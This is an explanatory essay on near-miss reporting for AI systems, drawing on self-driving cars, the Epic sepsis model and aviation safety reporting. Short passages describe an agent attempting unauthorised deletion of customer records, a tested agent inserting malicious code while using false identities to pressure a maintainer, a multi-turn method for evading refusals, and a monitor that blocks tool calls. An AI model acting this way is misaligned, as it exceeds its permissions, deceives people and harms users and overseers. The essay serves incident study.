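# Near-miss reporting and in-service feedback for deployed AI systems

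## What is a near miss when the component at fault has learned its behaviour?

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either by chance or because something stopped it. For example, two aircraft pass closer than the rules allow but both land safely, or a pharmacist spots the wrong drug before it leaves the counter. Aviation, nuclear power, the chemical industry and construction all have systems for reporting such events, so that someone can fix the cause before it injures anyone. However, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted near-miss surveillance for AI systems.

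The AI systems in question contain learned components, which are parts whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing out as rules. Examples include the vision software that picks out pedestrians for a car, the program that warns a hospital ward of a likely infection, and the language model behind a chatbot. Developers test these components before release, but some failures appear only afterwards. Developers depend on in-service feedback to find those failures. This feedback is any information about a system's behaviour that people or machines gather while it is in real use. Near-miss reports are one source of it, alongside logs, complaints and accident investigations.

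### From hazard to harm

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) review reporting in nine safety-critical industries and divide the path to harm from AI into four stages: hazard, situation, near miss and harm event. A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm once circumstances expose it. Suppose a car's vision software often fails to recognise a person pushing a bicycle at night. While the software runs only on the developer's test bench, the hazard exists but endangers nobody. Once owners drive the car after dark, the hazard becomes a situation, because it is now in an environment where it can hurt someone. If the software misses a man pushing a bicycle and the driver brakes in time, that is a near miss. If the driver is looking at a phone and the car hits the man, that is a harm event.

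Wei and Heim's examples involve general-purpose models. A dangerous capability in a model is a hazard, and releasing the model to the public creates the situation. It is a near miss if a user has the model make a political deepfake and social media platforms remove it before it spreads, and a harm event if attackers use a cyberweapon that the model produced.

Wei and Heim group hazards and situations, which are conditions, as "issues", and near misses and harm events, which are things that happen, as "incidents". The distinction matters because different people find them. A tester can discover an issue by probing a model before anything has gone wrong, whereas an incident is discovered only after the system is in use, often by a user or a bystander.

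Other bodies use the same words differently. The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation whose AI definitions many governments borrow, reserves "AI incident" for events that led to harm. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident an "AI hazard", as quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), so a near miss in Wei and Heim's terms is a hazard in the OECD's. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that takes submissions from anyone, counts both harm and "near harm" as incidents, while most laws that require companies to report mainly cover harm that has occurred. These differences affect any comparison of totals. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives 1,460 incidents for the database, and 9,218 incidents plus 5,312 hazards for the OECD's monitor. The OECD's figures also come from news articles, so they leave out near misses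 that nobody noticed.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) uses the definition of a hazard given by Nancy Leveson, an engineer who helped to found the field of system safety. She defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to an accident if the surroundings are bad enough. On this view, one faulty part does not make a hazard by itself, and a system of highly reliable parts can still be dangerous. Dobbe's example is the May 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla on its "Autopilot" setting failed to brake for a tractor-trailer crossing the highway, and the car's driver died. US accident investigators found that the control system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path and could not do so. They also found that the design let the driver stay disengaged for long periods. The hazard was the combination of software with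 that limit, a road with crossing traffic and a driver who had stopped watching.

Dobbe argues that engineers can either make the vision system detect crossing trucks or restrict its use to places where its errors cannot become dangerous. The second remedy sets an operating domain, meaning the conditions in which a system is meant to be used. A barrier is a person, device or rule that can stop a failure from becoming harm. In the Florida case, an attentive driver would have been one. If the same software missed a crossing truck on an earlier drive and the driver braked, that was a near miss, and the car could have recorded the braking but not the truck.

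### Why a wrong output is not enough

Learned components often make mistakes, but most endanger nobody. If a chatbot names the wrong capital of Australia in a pub quiz, that is not a near miss. An event counts only if harm was a realistic next step. One way to check is to work out what would probably have happened without whatever stopped the harm, with everything else unchanged. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, applies a similar test, which is whether damage or injury could easily have occurred with a slight shift in time or position.

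Record-keepers in medicine do not always make this check. According to *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care*, the World Health Organization's classification has no way to separate errors that carried no risk from errors that someone caught just in time. Among schemes that do, one distinguishes "no harm, impact prevented" from "no harm, impact not prevented", and two others record whether the error reached the patient and whether anyone intervened. The distinction affects how to read a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite to show that near misses far outnumber accidents. In that study, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Some of the harmless incidents may never have been dangerous, so 82% is better taken as an upper limit on the share of near misses.

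Even a strict definition of a near miss covers a large number of events. In *Fix and forget or fix and report*, an interview study of front-line hospital staff, a nurse describes someone grabbing the wrong bag of intravenous fluid during a busy shift, noticing, and putting it back. The nurse had been told to report this as a near miss, and objected that "we would drown in paperwork". The event fits the definition, since the wrong fluid was on its way to a patient. Whether to report it is a separate decision that depends on how many reports the hospital can read and act on. A company whose model answers millions of questions faces the same decision on a larger scale.

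### Four cases

A car's vision software stops detecting a pedestrian for half a second. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car covers about seven metres in that time. If she is standing on the pavement sixty metres ahead, the lapse is only a wrong output. If she is stepping off the kerb fifteen metres ahead, it is a near miss, because half a second of braking may decide whether the car hits her.

What prevented the harm depends on the rest of the car. The barrier may have been a tracking program that treated the pedestrian as still present and kept the car slowing, or the car may have driven on and avoided harm only because the pedestrian happened to reappear in the image soon enough. Wei and Heim's definition fits the first case badly, because they say that a near miss ends without harm "generally due to some circumstances beyond the system's control", and the tracker is part of the system. *Practice,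 perceived barriers and motivating factors to medical-incident reporting*, a survey of hospital staff in Uganda, defines a near miss as a mishap that does no harm "because of chance or because it is intercepted", which covers interception by anyone or anything. This definition seems better for cars, because the fault in the vision software is the same in both cases and the tracker may not prevent harm next time. Neither the pedestrian nor a passenger would have noticed anything, so the only evidence is a gap in the car's recordings, which will be found only if the car kept them and somebody looks.

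In a hospital, a learned model flags a patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and proposes an antibiotic. The doctor sees that the fever has another cause and overrides the alert. The doctor's judgement is the barrier. The event is a near miss if the patient is allergic to the proposed drug, but a nuisance if the alert would have led only to a second look at the chart. The doctor knows what happened, but the hospital's software records only the override. Doctors override correct alerts too, so someone has to ask the doctor or follow the patient's course to find out whether the alert was wrong. The doctor also may not report the event. In one account in *Fix and forget or fix and report*, nurses did not consider a physician's order in the wrong patient's chart a near miss if they had a chance to fix it.

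Software agents leave the best record. An agent is a program in which a language model acts by calling tools, for instance to send an email or change a database. Suppose an agent tries to delete customer records without permission, and a permission check blocks the call. The check is the barrier, and the agent's operator can know within seconds. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a design of this kind, in which a set of rules compares each tool call with the agent's plan before the call runs, and either passes it, blocks it or returns a correction. The system logs each call that fails the check, and the agent may revise its plan and try again up to a set limit. After that, the system blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history.

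Only some blocked calls are near misses. One rejected call in the paper is a request that lacks a user's identification number. It would most likely have failed harmlessly if it had gone through, whereas the deletion would have destroyed data. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that three US agencies made a similar distinction for highly capable agents in October 2026, limiting "control near-misses" to events with a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

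Sometimes the barrier is outside the operator's organisation. In tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran in July 2026, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, according to Eurasia Review's opinion piece *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The maintainer, an outsider, was therefore the barrier and also held part of the evidence.

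A near miss is hardest to see when a chatbot tells someone the wrong dose of a medicine and she does not take it. If she decided against it because the leaflet in the packet gave a lower figure, the leaflet and her habit of checking were the barrier. If she forgot, or her headache went away, it was luck, and she has no reason to think the answer was wrong. The company that runs the chatbot may have the conversation on file, but the text alone does not show whether she meant to take the medicine. A student who asked the same question for an essay would have received the same wrong number with no danger to anyone. Sidhu and colleagues note that some incidents with diffuse effects come to light only if the people affected report them, so a near miss that the user does not notice may never be discovered.

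### What changes when the component has learned its behaviour

Similar events can happen with ordinary software, or with no software. But a learned component can fail without an error message. When a conventional program meets a missing file or an impossible sensor reading, it often stops or writes an error code. It can also fail silently, though programmers can write checks for the faults they foresee. A learned component turns almost any input into an output of the usual form. For example, a pedestrian detector returns no box both when the road is empty and when it has missed a pedestrian. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. That figure covers service failures in general, so it is only a rough indication of how often monitors miss wrong answers.

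The other difference is that a model's fault is present in every copy. If one pilot misreads an instrument, the next may read it correctly, but every car running the same version of the vision software has the same trouble with people pushing bicycles. A single good report of a near miss can therefore be very valuable, because it is evidence about the whole fleet. A badly designed brake is also in every car of its type, but an engineer can usually trace the fault to a drawing, while a learned fault is spread across a very large number of fitted values.

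The copies share the same hazard but operate in different situations. A car that never leaves a motorway may never meet a man with a bicycle, and two companies may put the same language model behind quite different permission checks. This makes it hard to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's open problems whether a recurring failure, or one model's harm spread over many deployments, counts as one incident or many.

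### The feedback loop

To learn from a near miss, an organisation has to notice it, report it, classify it, analyse it, correct the cause and check the correction. Wei and Heim find roughly this order in research on safety learning, and judge that the process is not yet mature in AI.

In the case of the man with the bicycle, the driver who braked may notice that the car had not reacted, or a program may flag every sudden braking for review. The driver or the carmaker then reports the event to people who can act on it, above all the developer of the vision software. Someone at the developer sorts the report by deciding whether harm could realistically have followed, how bad it could have been, and whether other drivers have reported the same thing.

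The next step is analysis. Dobbe, following Leveson, warns that investigators who trace a single chain of causes tend to stop at a technical fault or an operator's error. In this case, they might stop after finding that the training images contained few people with bicycles, but it also matters why the driver was the only barrier left.

The correction depends on what they find. Retraining the model is the obvious option, but *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) says an AI deployment should also use field observations to update evaluations, change the interface, revise policies and give operators new guidance. The carmaker could also narrow the operating domain and switch off automated driving at night.

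The last step is to check whether the failure comes back. *AIR* (2026), which describes an incident-response system for software agents, includes a small experiment that does this. In the first round, agents worked through a set of tasks with no protective rules, and the system wrote a rule after each incident. In the second, it added or refined rules wherever incidents still occurred, and a third round tested the result. Incidents fell sharply, and the third round required no new rules. All three rounds drew on the same range of risks, so the experiment shows that the rules stopped related failures but not how well they would work against a new kind.

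## Why do failures of learned components survive testing before release?

Like the *AIR* experiment, tests before release expose only the faults that their test cases provoke. A fault may be too rare to appear in the number of tests a developer can run. Conditions may change after release, or people may use the system in ways that no tester tried. If the test set has the same gaps as the training data, a model can score well and still be wrong about whatever is missing from both.

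### Rare failures

Suppose a component passes n independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero failures in 10,000 tests therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

Even 10,000 tests without a failure can't rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate just under 3 in 10,000. If people then use the component 10 million times a day, that rate means almost 3,000 failures a day. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance of staying hidden through 10,000 tests, yet after release it appears about 100 times a day. Ruling out a fault that frequent takes about 300,000 tests without a failure, and the tests must be independent and resemble real use. Ten thousand rewordings of the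 same fifty questions may reveal little more than fifty tests would.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. That is the most favourable case, because it assumes no deaths. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human one, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet.

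The distances are so long because deaths are rare. For reported injuries, at 77 per 100 million miles, the required failure-free distance is only 3.9 million miles, which the same fleet could drive in two months. Road tests can therefore show a good deal about frequent failures but very little about the rarest and worst ones. A fleet of 2,500 cars at the same pace would cover the required 275 million miles in six months, but a company that runs so many cars has probably already released them. The result would also apply only to the software that drove those miles, and Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, doubt that anyone could afford to repeat such a campaign before every update.

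### Many different surprises

Developers fix the failures they find, but whether enough testing would remove nearly all of them depends on how many kinds of failure there are. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, the engineer Philip Koopman (2018) compares two cases in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles, while in the second there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles.

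Suppose two self-driving cars each encounter a surprise once every million miles on average, but one car's surprises come in 100 equally likely kinds and the other's in 100,000. After a billion miles of testing, each car has encountered about 1,000 surprises. The first has encountered each kind about ten times, so its engineers may have fixed them all. The second has encountered only about 1% of its kinds, and fixing those lengthens the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to just 1.01 million.

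A distribution like the one with 100,000 kinds is heavy-tailed, meaning that each rare event is very unlikely, but there are so many that together they make up much of the risk. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concludes that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make a car facing such a distribution acceptably safe.

Unusual situations may come in many kinds. A street scene varies in many respects at once, and the forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues that the number of unusual combinations grows exponentially with the number of respects. A combination can be unusual even when everything in it is ordinary. A more recent essay, Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, describes a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign. The car should stop, let the pedestrian cross, and go. If the person is instead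 a road worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign round. Training images could include thousands of people, poles and stop signs without teaching a car to tell these two cases apart.

The forum post also includes the objection that a tail has to end somewhere, as an insurer cannot lose more than the value of every building it covers. But a limit on the size of a loss does not limit the number of ways it can happen. A better objection is that Koopman's arithmetic assumes each fix removes only one kind of surprise. Training a car on people pushing bicycles might also help it with people pushing prams, so a few fixes could remove many kinds. However, Koopman warns in a recent essay that retraining sometimes fails to correct even the fault it was aimed at.

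It remains uncertain how heavy the tail is for driving, and Koopman's slide puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". How often failures repeat during testing gives some indication. In the example, about 900 of the 1,000 surprises repeat an earlier one if there are 100 kinds, but about 995 are new if there are 100,000 kinds. A developer whose latest failures are still mostly of new kinds should expect many more after release.

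### Changed conditions and different users

The 3/n bound holds only while real use resembles the tests. Koopman's simplest example is a car that learned to drive from data collected on sunny days and then meets rain. Companies that expand to more cities also expose their cars to more situations missing from the training data. Some of these situations affect much of a fleet at once, such as a power cut in which many robotaxis may need help from the company's remote staff.

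Releasing a model can change the conditions in which it operates. Once a hospital installs a model that warns of sepsis, its doctors may order antibiotics and blood cultures at different times than before. The patient records that feed the model then differ from those its developer used. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, describe this as a widely recognised problem with no standard solution.

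Users also differ from testers. Kalra and Paddock note that developers almost always test self-driving cars with a trained operator ready to take control. After sale, the same kind of software may be supervised much less closely, as in the Florida crash, where the driver had stopped watching. Similarly, *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* describes how people often accept incorrect AI advice, and how months of satisfactory use can make them rely on a system more than its accuracy warrants. Testers look for mistakes and use the system only briefly, so they are less likely to develop this reliance.

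Length of use also matters for chatbots and agents. A language model that passes single-question tests can still fail in a long conversation, where someone can spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages and use each refusal to adjust the next one. If the system keeps a memory between sessions, a false statement stored in one conversation can affect its answers in a later one. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting*, a perspective piece, does not estimate how often these failures happen, but developers have withdrawn chatbot updates over behaviour that became clear only after release.

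### Blind spots shared by training and testing

Developers commonly make a test set by holding back part of the data they collected for training. This measures how well the model handles more data of the same kind, but anything missing from the collected data is also missing from the test set. Koopman's team found that an early vision system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training images included neither rain nor construction zones. Test images from the same drives would also have contained few people in such clothing.

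Tests can also define failure too narrowly. Koopman and Widen (2024) discuss automated cars that stop because they cannot handle a situation safely and then block emergency vehicles. A test that counts only collisions would record such a stop as a success.

The labels used for the Epic sepsis model left a blind spot in its testing. Epic Systems supplies software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems. Its first sepsis model drew on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it.

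*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on records of 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The model produced a new score every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations (7%), and the area under the curve was 0.63. At the alert threshold the study examined, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%) while raising alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. Warnings are most useful for patients with sepsis whom doctors have not given antibiotics in time, and the model identified only 183 such patients.

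Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply differently, and had set its onset at the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it, but "we know that clinicians miss sepsis", Singh said. The first model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's decision to treat could raise the score. A test that uses the same labels can count a warning that comes after that decision as a success, and it leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody recognised.

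The Michigan team used a definition of sepsis closer to the one US public health authorities use, and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Singh acknowledged that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. That is fair, but a hospital wants such a model to find patients its doctors have not yet noticed, and Epic's definition was a poor measure of that.

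Later work supports this finding from a single health system. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combines three studies, covering 922,754 cases, and reports a pooled figure of 0.65. Results varied widely between hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. Differences in conditions of use therefore probably contributed to the poor performance, along with the fault in the labels.

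Epic's second version, released in 2022, addressed earlier criticisms of its method and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. In a 2026 study, Wong and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems and found areas under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, broadly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. It outperformed the first version at every site. False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. All four sites had adjusted the model beforehand, so the results may not apply to a hospital that skips this step. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

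The new study still misses some sepsis cases. It counts a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered cultures and gave antibiotics, so it misses patients whose sepsis went untreated. It also excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

### Can simulation and larger test sets close the gap?

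In simulation, engineers can run the scene of the man with the bicycle at every speed and in every light without endangering anyone, and can check each new version of the software against every failure they already know about. They can also make dangerous scenes far more frequent than they are on the road and correct for this when they estimate the failure rate. But that estimate depends on the accuracy of their assumptions about how often each scene occurs and how faithfully the simulator reproduces it. Koopman objects that simulation "only tests things you have thought of".

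Koopman and Wagner consider a generous testing program of 10 billion simulated miles, built from 100 million miles of recorded driving and checked by 10 million miles of road tests. An event that happens on average once in 100 million miles has about a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings and about a 90% chance of being absent from the road tests. If it is missing from the recordings, simulating more miles will not add it unless an engineer happens to imagine it. There may be many such events, and together they may occur often enough to invalidate a claim that the car is as safe as a human driver.

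Larger test sets lower the 3/n bound in proportion, which helps with moderately rare faults and when there are few kinds of failure. They do not help when every case has the same wrong label. Reviewers of 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan found a weakness that more than 400,000 encounters in Epic's own data had not revealed, because the reviewers used a different definition. If the concern is shared blind spots, a smaller test by outsiders with their own data is probably more useful than a larger one by the developer.

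Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation and other methods alongside road tests, but still expected that "uncertainty will remain". Koopman and Wagner argue that this creates a deadlock, because only large-scale use can establish how safe a car is, but the uncertainty is a reason not to allow large-scale use. They propose that developers release a car once feasible testing and sound engineering support a reasonable expectation of safety, perhaps with a small pilot fleet first, and then investigate every incident, including near misses. If near misses are much more common than crashes and have the same causes, developers can correct many of those causes before many crashes occur. Koopman and Wagner also warn developers against justifying low standards before release by arguing that later updates will fix the bugs.

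## How does aviation collect and use reports of near misses?

Koopman and Wagner's proposal to investigate every incident, including near misses, follows a practice that aviation has had for fifty years. In the United States, the practice began after TWA Flight 514 crashed on 1 December 1974. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

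The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, asked the space agency NASA to build a system for reporting near misses. That system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), opened in April 1976 and still operates. Aviation has since added other reporting and monitoring systems, each of which records events that the others leave out.

### The layers

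Some reports are compulsory. In the European Union, Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers and others to report listed kinds of event, normally within 72 hours. US air traffic controllers must file a mandatory occurrence report by the end of their shift if, for example, they suspect that two aircraft came closer than the rules allow. Compulsory reporting covers only the listed events, and someone still has to notice the event and file the report. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the US reporting systems in detail in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), its final report on a collision near Washington that killed 67 people in January 2025.

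The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes voluntary reports from anyone who works in aviation, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. They can describe hazards as well as events, so a pilot can report a confusing chart before anyone misreads it. Reporters can also explain what they expected and misunderstood, which flight recorders don't capture.

Airlines run their own voluntary reporting schemes, called Aviation Safety Action Programs. A committee of management, union and FAA representatives reviews each report and rejects any that involve gross negligence, crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. Nobody may use an accepted report as grounds for discipline. Because the airline and the regulator both sit on the committee, its members can agree on a correction, whereas NASA can only pass on a warning. Controllers have a similar programme, and the FAA can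 match a controller's report with a pilot's report of the same event.

All these reports depend on a person noticing that something went wrong. Airlines with flight-data monitoring programmes can also find deviations that nobody noticed, by searching the data from their aircraft's recorders. The data can show that a pilot flew above an altitude limit even if the pilot never realised it, but they do not show why it happened.

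Radar also shows how close aircraft come to each other, including aircraft whose operators have no monitoring programme. The FAA's Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment system automatically examines every encounter in which two airborne aircraft come within 8.33 nautical miles of each other horizontally. It calculates an index from their current distance, projected closest distance and closing speed. If the index passes a threshold, the system sends the encounter to a reviewer. Such a threshold is a trigger, a preset condition that makes a system record an event for review. Radar data do not show whether the pilots could see each other, so an encounter that looks alarming may have been routine.

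Since 2007 the FAA has pooled much of this material in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). By 2024 it had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines, and its analysts could draw on radar data from over 120 million flights. A contractor, the MITRE Corporation, removes identifying details from the companies' data before analysing it. Access is so restricted that even the NTSB may request information only about specific airline accidents, and the programme's board must approve each request.

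### The path of one report through ASRS

A pilot can file an ASRS report online or on paper, which takes about half an hour. Most reports now come through airlines, which forward them from their own reporting schemes. In September 2025, NASA estimated that ASRS would receive 126,000 reports a year, including 107,100 forwarded by airlines.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts then read each report within five working days. The analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, sort the report into broad categories and decide how to handle it. If it describes a serious hazard, they can send an alert without waiting for a full analysis. They also combine reports of the same event into one record.

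ASRS records a broad category for every report, but its analysts select only some for full analysis and entry into the public database. An analyst codes each selected event in a standard vocabulary and may telephone the reporter to clarify details. NASA then de-identifies the report by removing whatever could reveal who made it. It returns the strip at the top of the form, which carries the reporter's name and address and a date stamp. After a final check of the coding, NASA adds the record to the database and destroys the original, so nobody can trace the record to its author or ask the author further questions.

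The returned strip is the reporter's proof of filing, which is needed to claim limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot meets certain conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The pilot must also prove that they sent the report to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

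These terms are an example of just culture, a policy that does not punish honest mistakes but still punishes gross negligence and intentional violations. Because the terms exclude accidents, they give people a reason to report near misses in particular. They protect individuals, so they do not show whether immunity would suit an AI company.

ASRS has received over 2.3 million reports since 1976 and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, although it received only 8,846 in February 2026. NASA counts more than 8,150 alerts since 1976, or about one for every 280 reports. Processing the reports costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 per report. At that price, most reports can get only a brief reading, so the system's value depends heavily on whether analysts pick the right ones to examine closely.

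Some alerts lead to quick and inexpensive corrections. In 2023, NASA warned the FAA that two charts showed different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting near a radio beacon, and the FAA agreed to correct them. After another alert that year, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that crews would not mistake a closed area of pavement for one in use. NASA has no authority to order corrections, and it chose these examples as successes, so they do not show how often alerts lead to corrections. NASA also accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

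### Feedback on an automated adviser

Reports and recordings can also reveal how an automated system behaves in use. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and warns the crew of a possible collision. In a traffic advisory, a voice announces "Traffic, traffic" and the crew should look for the other aircraft. In a resolution advisory, TCAS instructs the crew to climb or descend, for example. Airlines train crews to follow these instructions promptly, even if they conflict with the controller's.

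An unnecessary TCAS advisory sounds exactly like a necessary one. Learned components raise a similar difficulty, although TCAS, unlike them, was not trained on data. Flight recorders capture resolution advisories on nearly all flights in the ASIAS data, ground receivers can pick them up, and controllers must file a report when a pilot tells them about one.

TCAS is known to issue resolution advisories when neither aircraft is in danger. If one aircraft climbs or descends quickly before levelling off 1,000 feet from another, as air traffic control intended, TCAS detects the high vertical speed and can issue an advisory to the other aircraft. Engineers have changed the algorithm to reduce these alerts, but the NTSB reports that they still occur. The software has gone through versions 6.04a, 7.0 and 7.1, with the most notable changes in 7.1, which refined the logic of the resolution advisories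 and the wording of the alerts. The wording matters because an advisory prevents a collision only if the crew understands it and acts on it.

Resolution advisories are also common when pilots deliberately pass close to another aircraft that they can see. To limit these nuisance alerts, the designers of TCAS suppressed resolution advisories near the ground, below 900 feet for a descending aircraft. The crew of a landing airliner therefore lacks this protection for the last part of the flight, and the airline's recordings contain no resolution advisories from below that height, however close another aircraft comes.

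A successor called ACAS X also uses position data that aircraft broadcast. The NTSB says that it can use probabilistic models based on machine learning, which makes it more like the learned components discussed so far. In simulations based on real encounters, the version for airliners improved safety by 20% and raised 65% fewer alerts. Engineers completed its technical standard in 2018, but no airliner was using it when the NTSB published its report in 2026. Boeing and Airbus would not install equipment that they could not certify in Europe, and European regulators did not recognise the standard until March 2025.

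### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, PSA Airlines Flight 5342 was approaching Reagan National Airport with 64 people on board. An Army Black Hawk helicopter with a crew of three was flying south along the Potomac River on a published path called Route 4. A controller asked the airliner to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, which took it across the helicopter's path. When the controller told the helicopter crew about the airliner, the crew replied that they had it in sight and asked for visual separation, meaning they would keep clear of it by eye.

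The airliner's TCAS gave a traffic alert about 20 seconds before the impact, but the airliner was too low for a resolution advisory. The controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the airliner, but they did not hear the instruction because someone in the helicopter had pressed a microphone button at that moment. The two aircraft collided at 278 feet above sea level, and everyone on board both died.

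The helicopter route left little room for error. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy puts the vertical gap between a helicopter and a descending airliner at about 75 feet when the helicopter is over the eastern shoreline at the maximum height of 200 feet. The gap would be smaller if the helicopter were further west or the airliner were slightly below its normal descent path.

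Airliners and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport many times before, and almost every layer contained some record of it.

| Record of airplanes and helicopters near the airport | Period | Events | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to airline programmes | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 26 | FAA air traffic organisation, ASIAS |
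| Mandatory occurrence reports | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 | FAA air traffic organisation, ASIAS |
| ASRS reports | 1988–2024 | 33 | Public |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | 0 | Army |
| TCAS traffic advisories in flight data | 2021–2024 | 5,328 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| TCAS resolution advisories in flight data | 2021–2024 | 78 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Radar: under 1 nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 | FAA air traffic organisation, ASIAS |
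| Radar: under 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 85 | FAA air traffic organisation, ASIAS |

These counts overlap, so they cannot be added together. The figure of 15,214 equals 1.6% of the 944,179 commercial operations at the airport in that period, but it counts how often aircraft came close to each other, not how often a collision was likely. Many of the pilots may have been keeping apart by sight, as the rules allowed. The 85 closest radar encounters, about one in every 11,000 operations, are better candidates for near misses. All of them involved an arriving airplane. They were counted separately from the 85 pilot reports, and nobody has shown how far the two sets overlap.

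#### Why the records did not lead to action

The Army had the least information. Its aviation brigade had no flight-data monitoring programme for its helicopters. Defence department policy required one, but an Army official testified that the department had declined to fund it. FAA radar data later showed that, in the 13 months before the accident, 260 of the 523 helicopter flights on the stretch of Route 4 where the collision happened exceeded its height limit at least once. A monitoring programme might have found this. The Army did not take part in ASIAS or ask the FAA for data. PSA Airlines took part in ASIAS but had no access to the radar measurements of how close aircraft came to each other.

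The FAA had access to nearly all the data, but one of its measures made the risk look lower than average. Between February 2020 and February 2025, flights near the airport had 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000, against a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. But most of the danger on the approach to runway 33 was at heights where TCAS suppresses those advisories. TCAS still issues traffic advisories at those heights, but about half the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record them for monitoring. Analysts at the FAA and ASIAS also combined all the traffic at each airport, which obscured the risk from helicopters.

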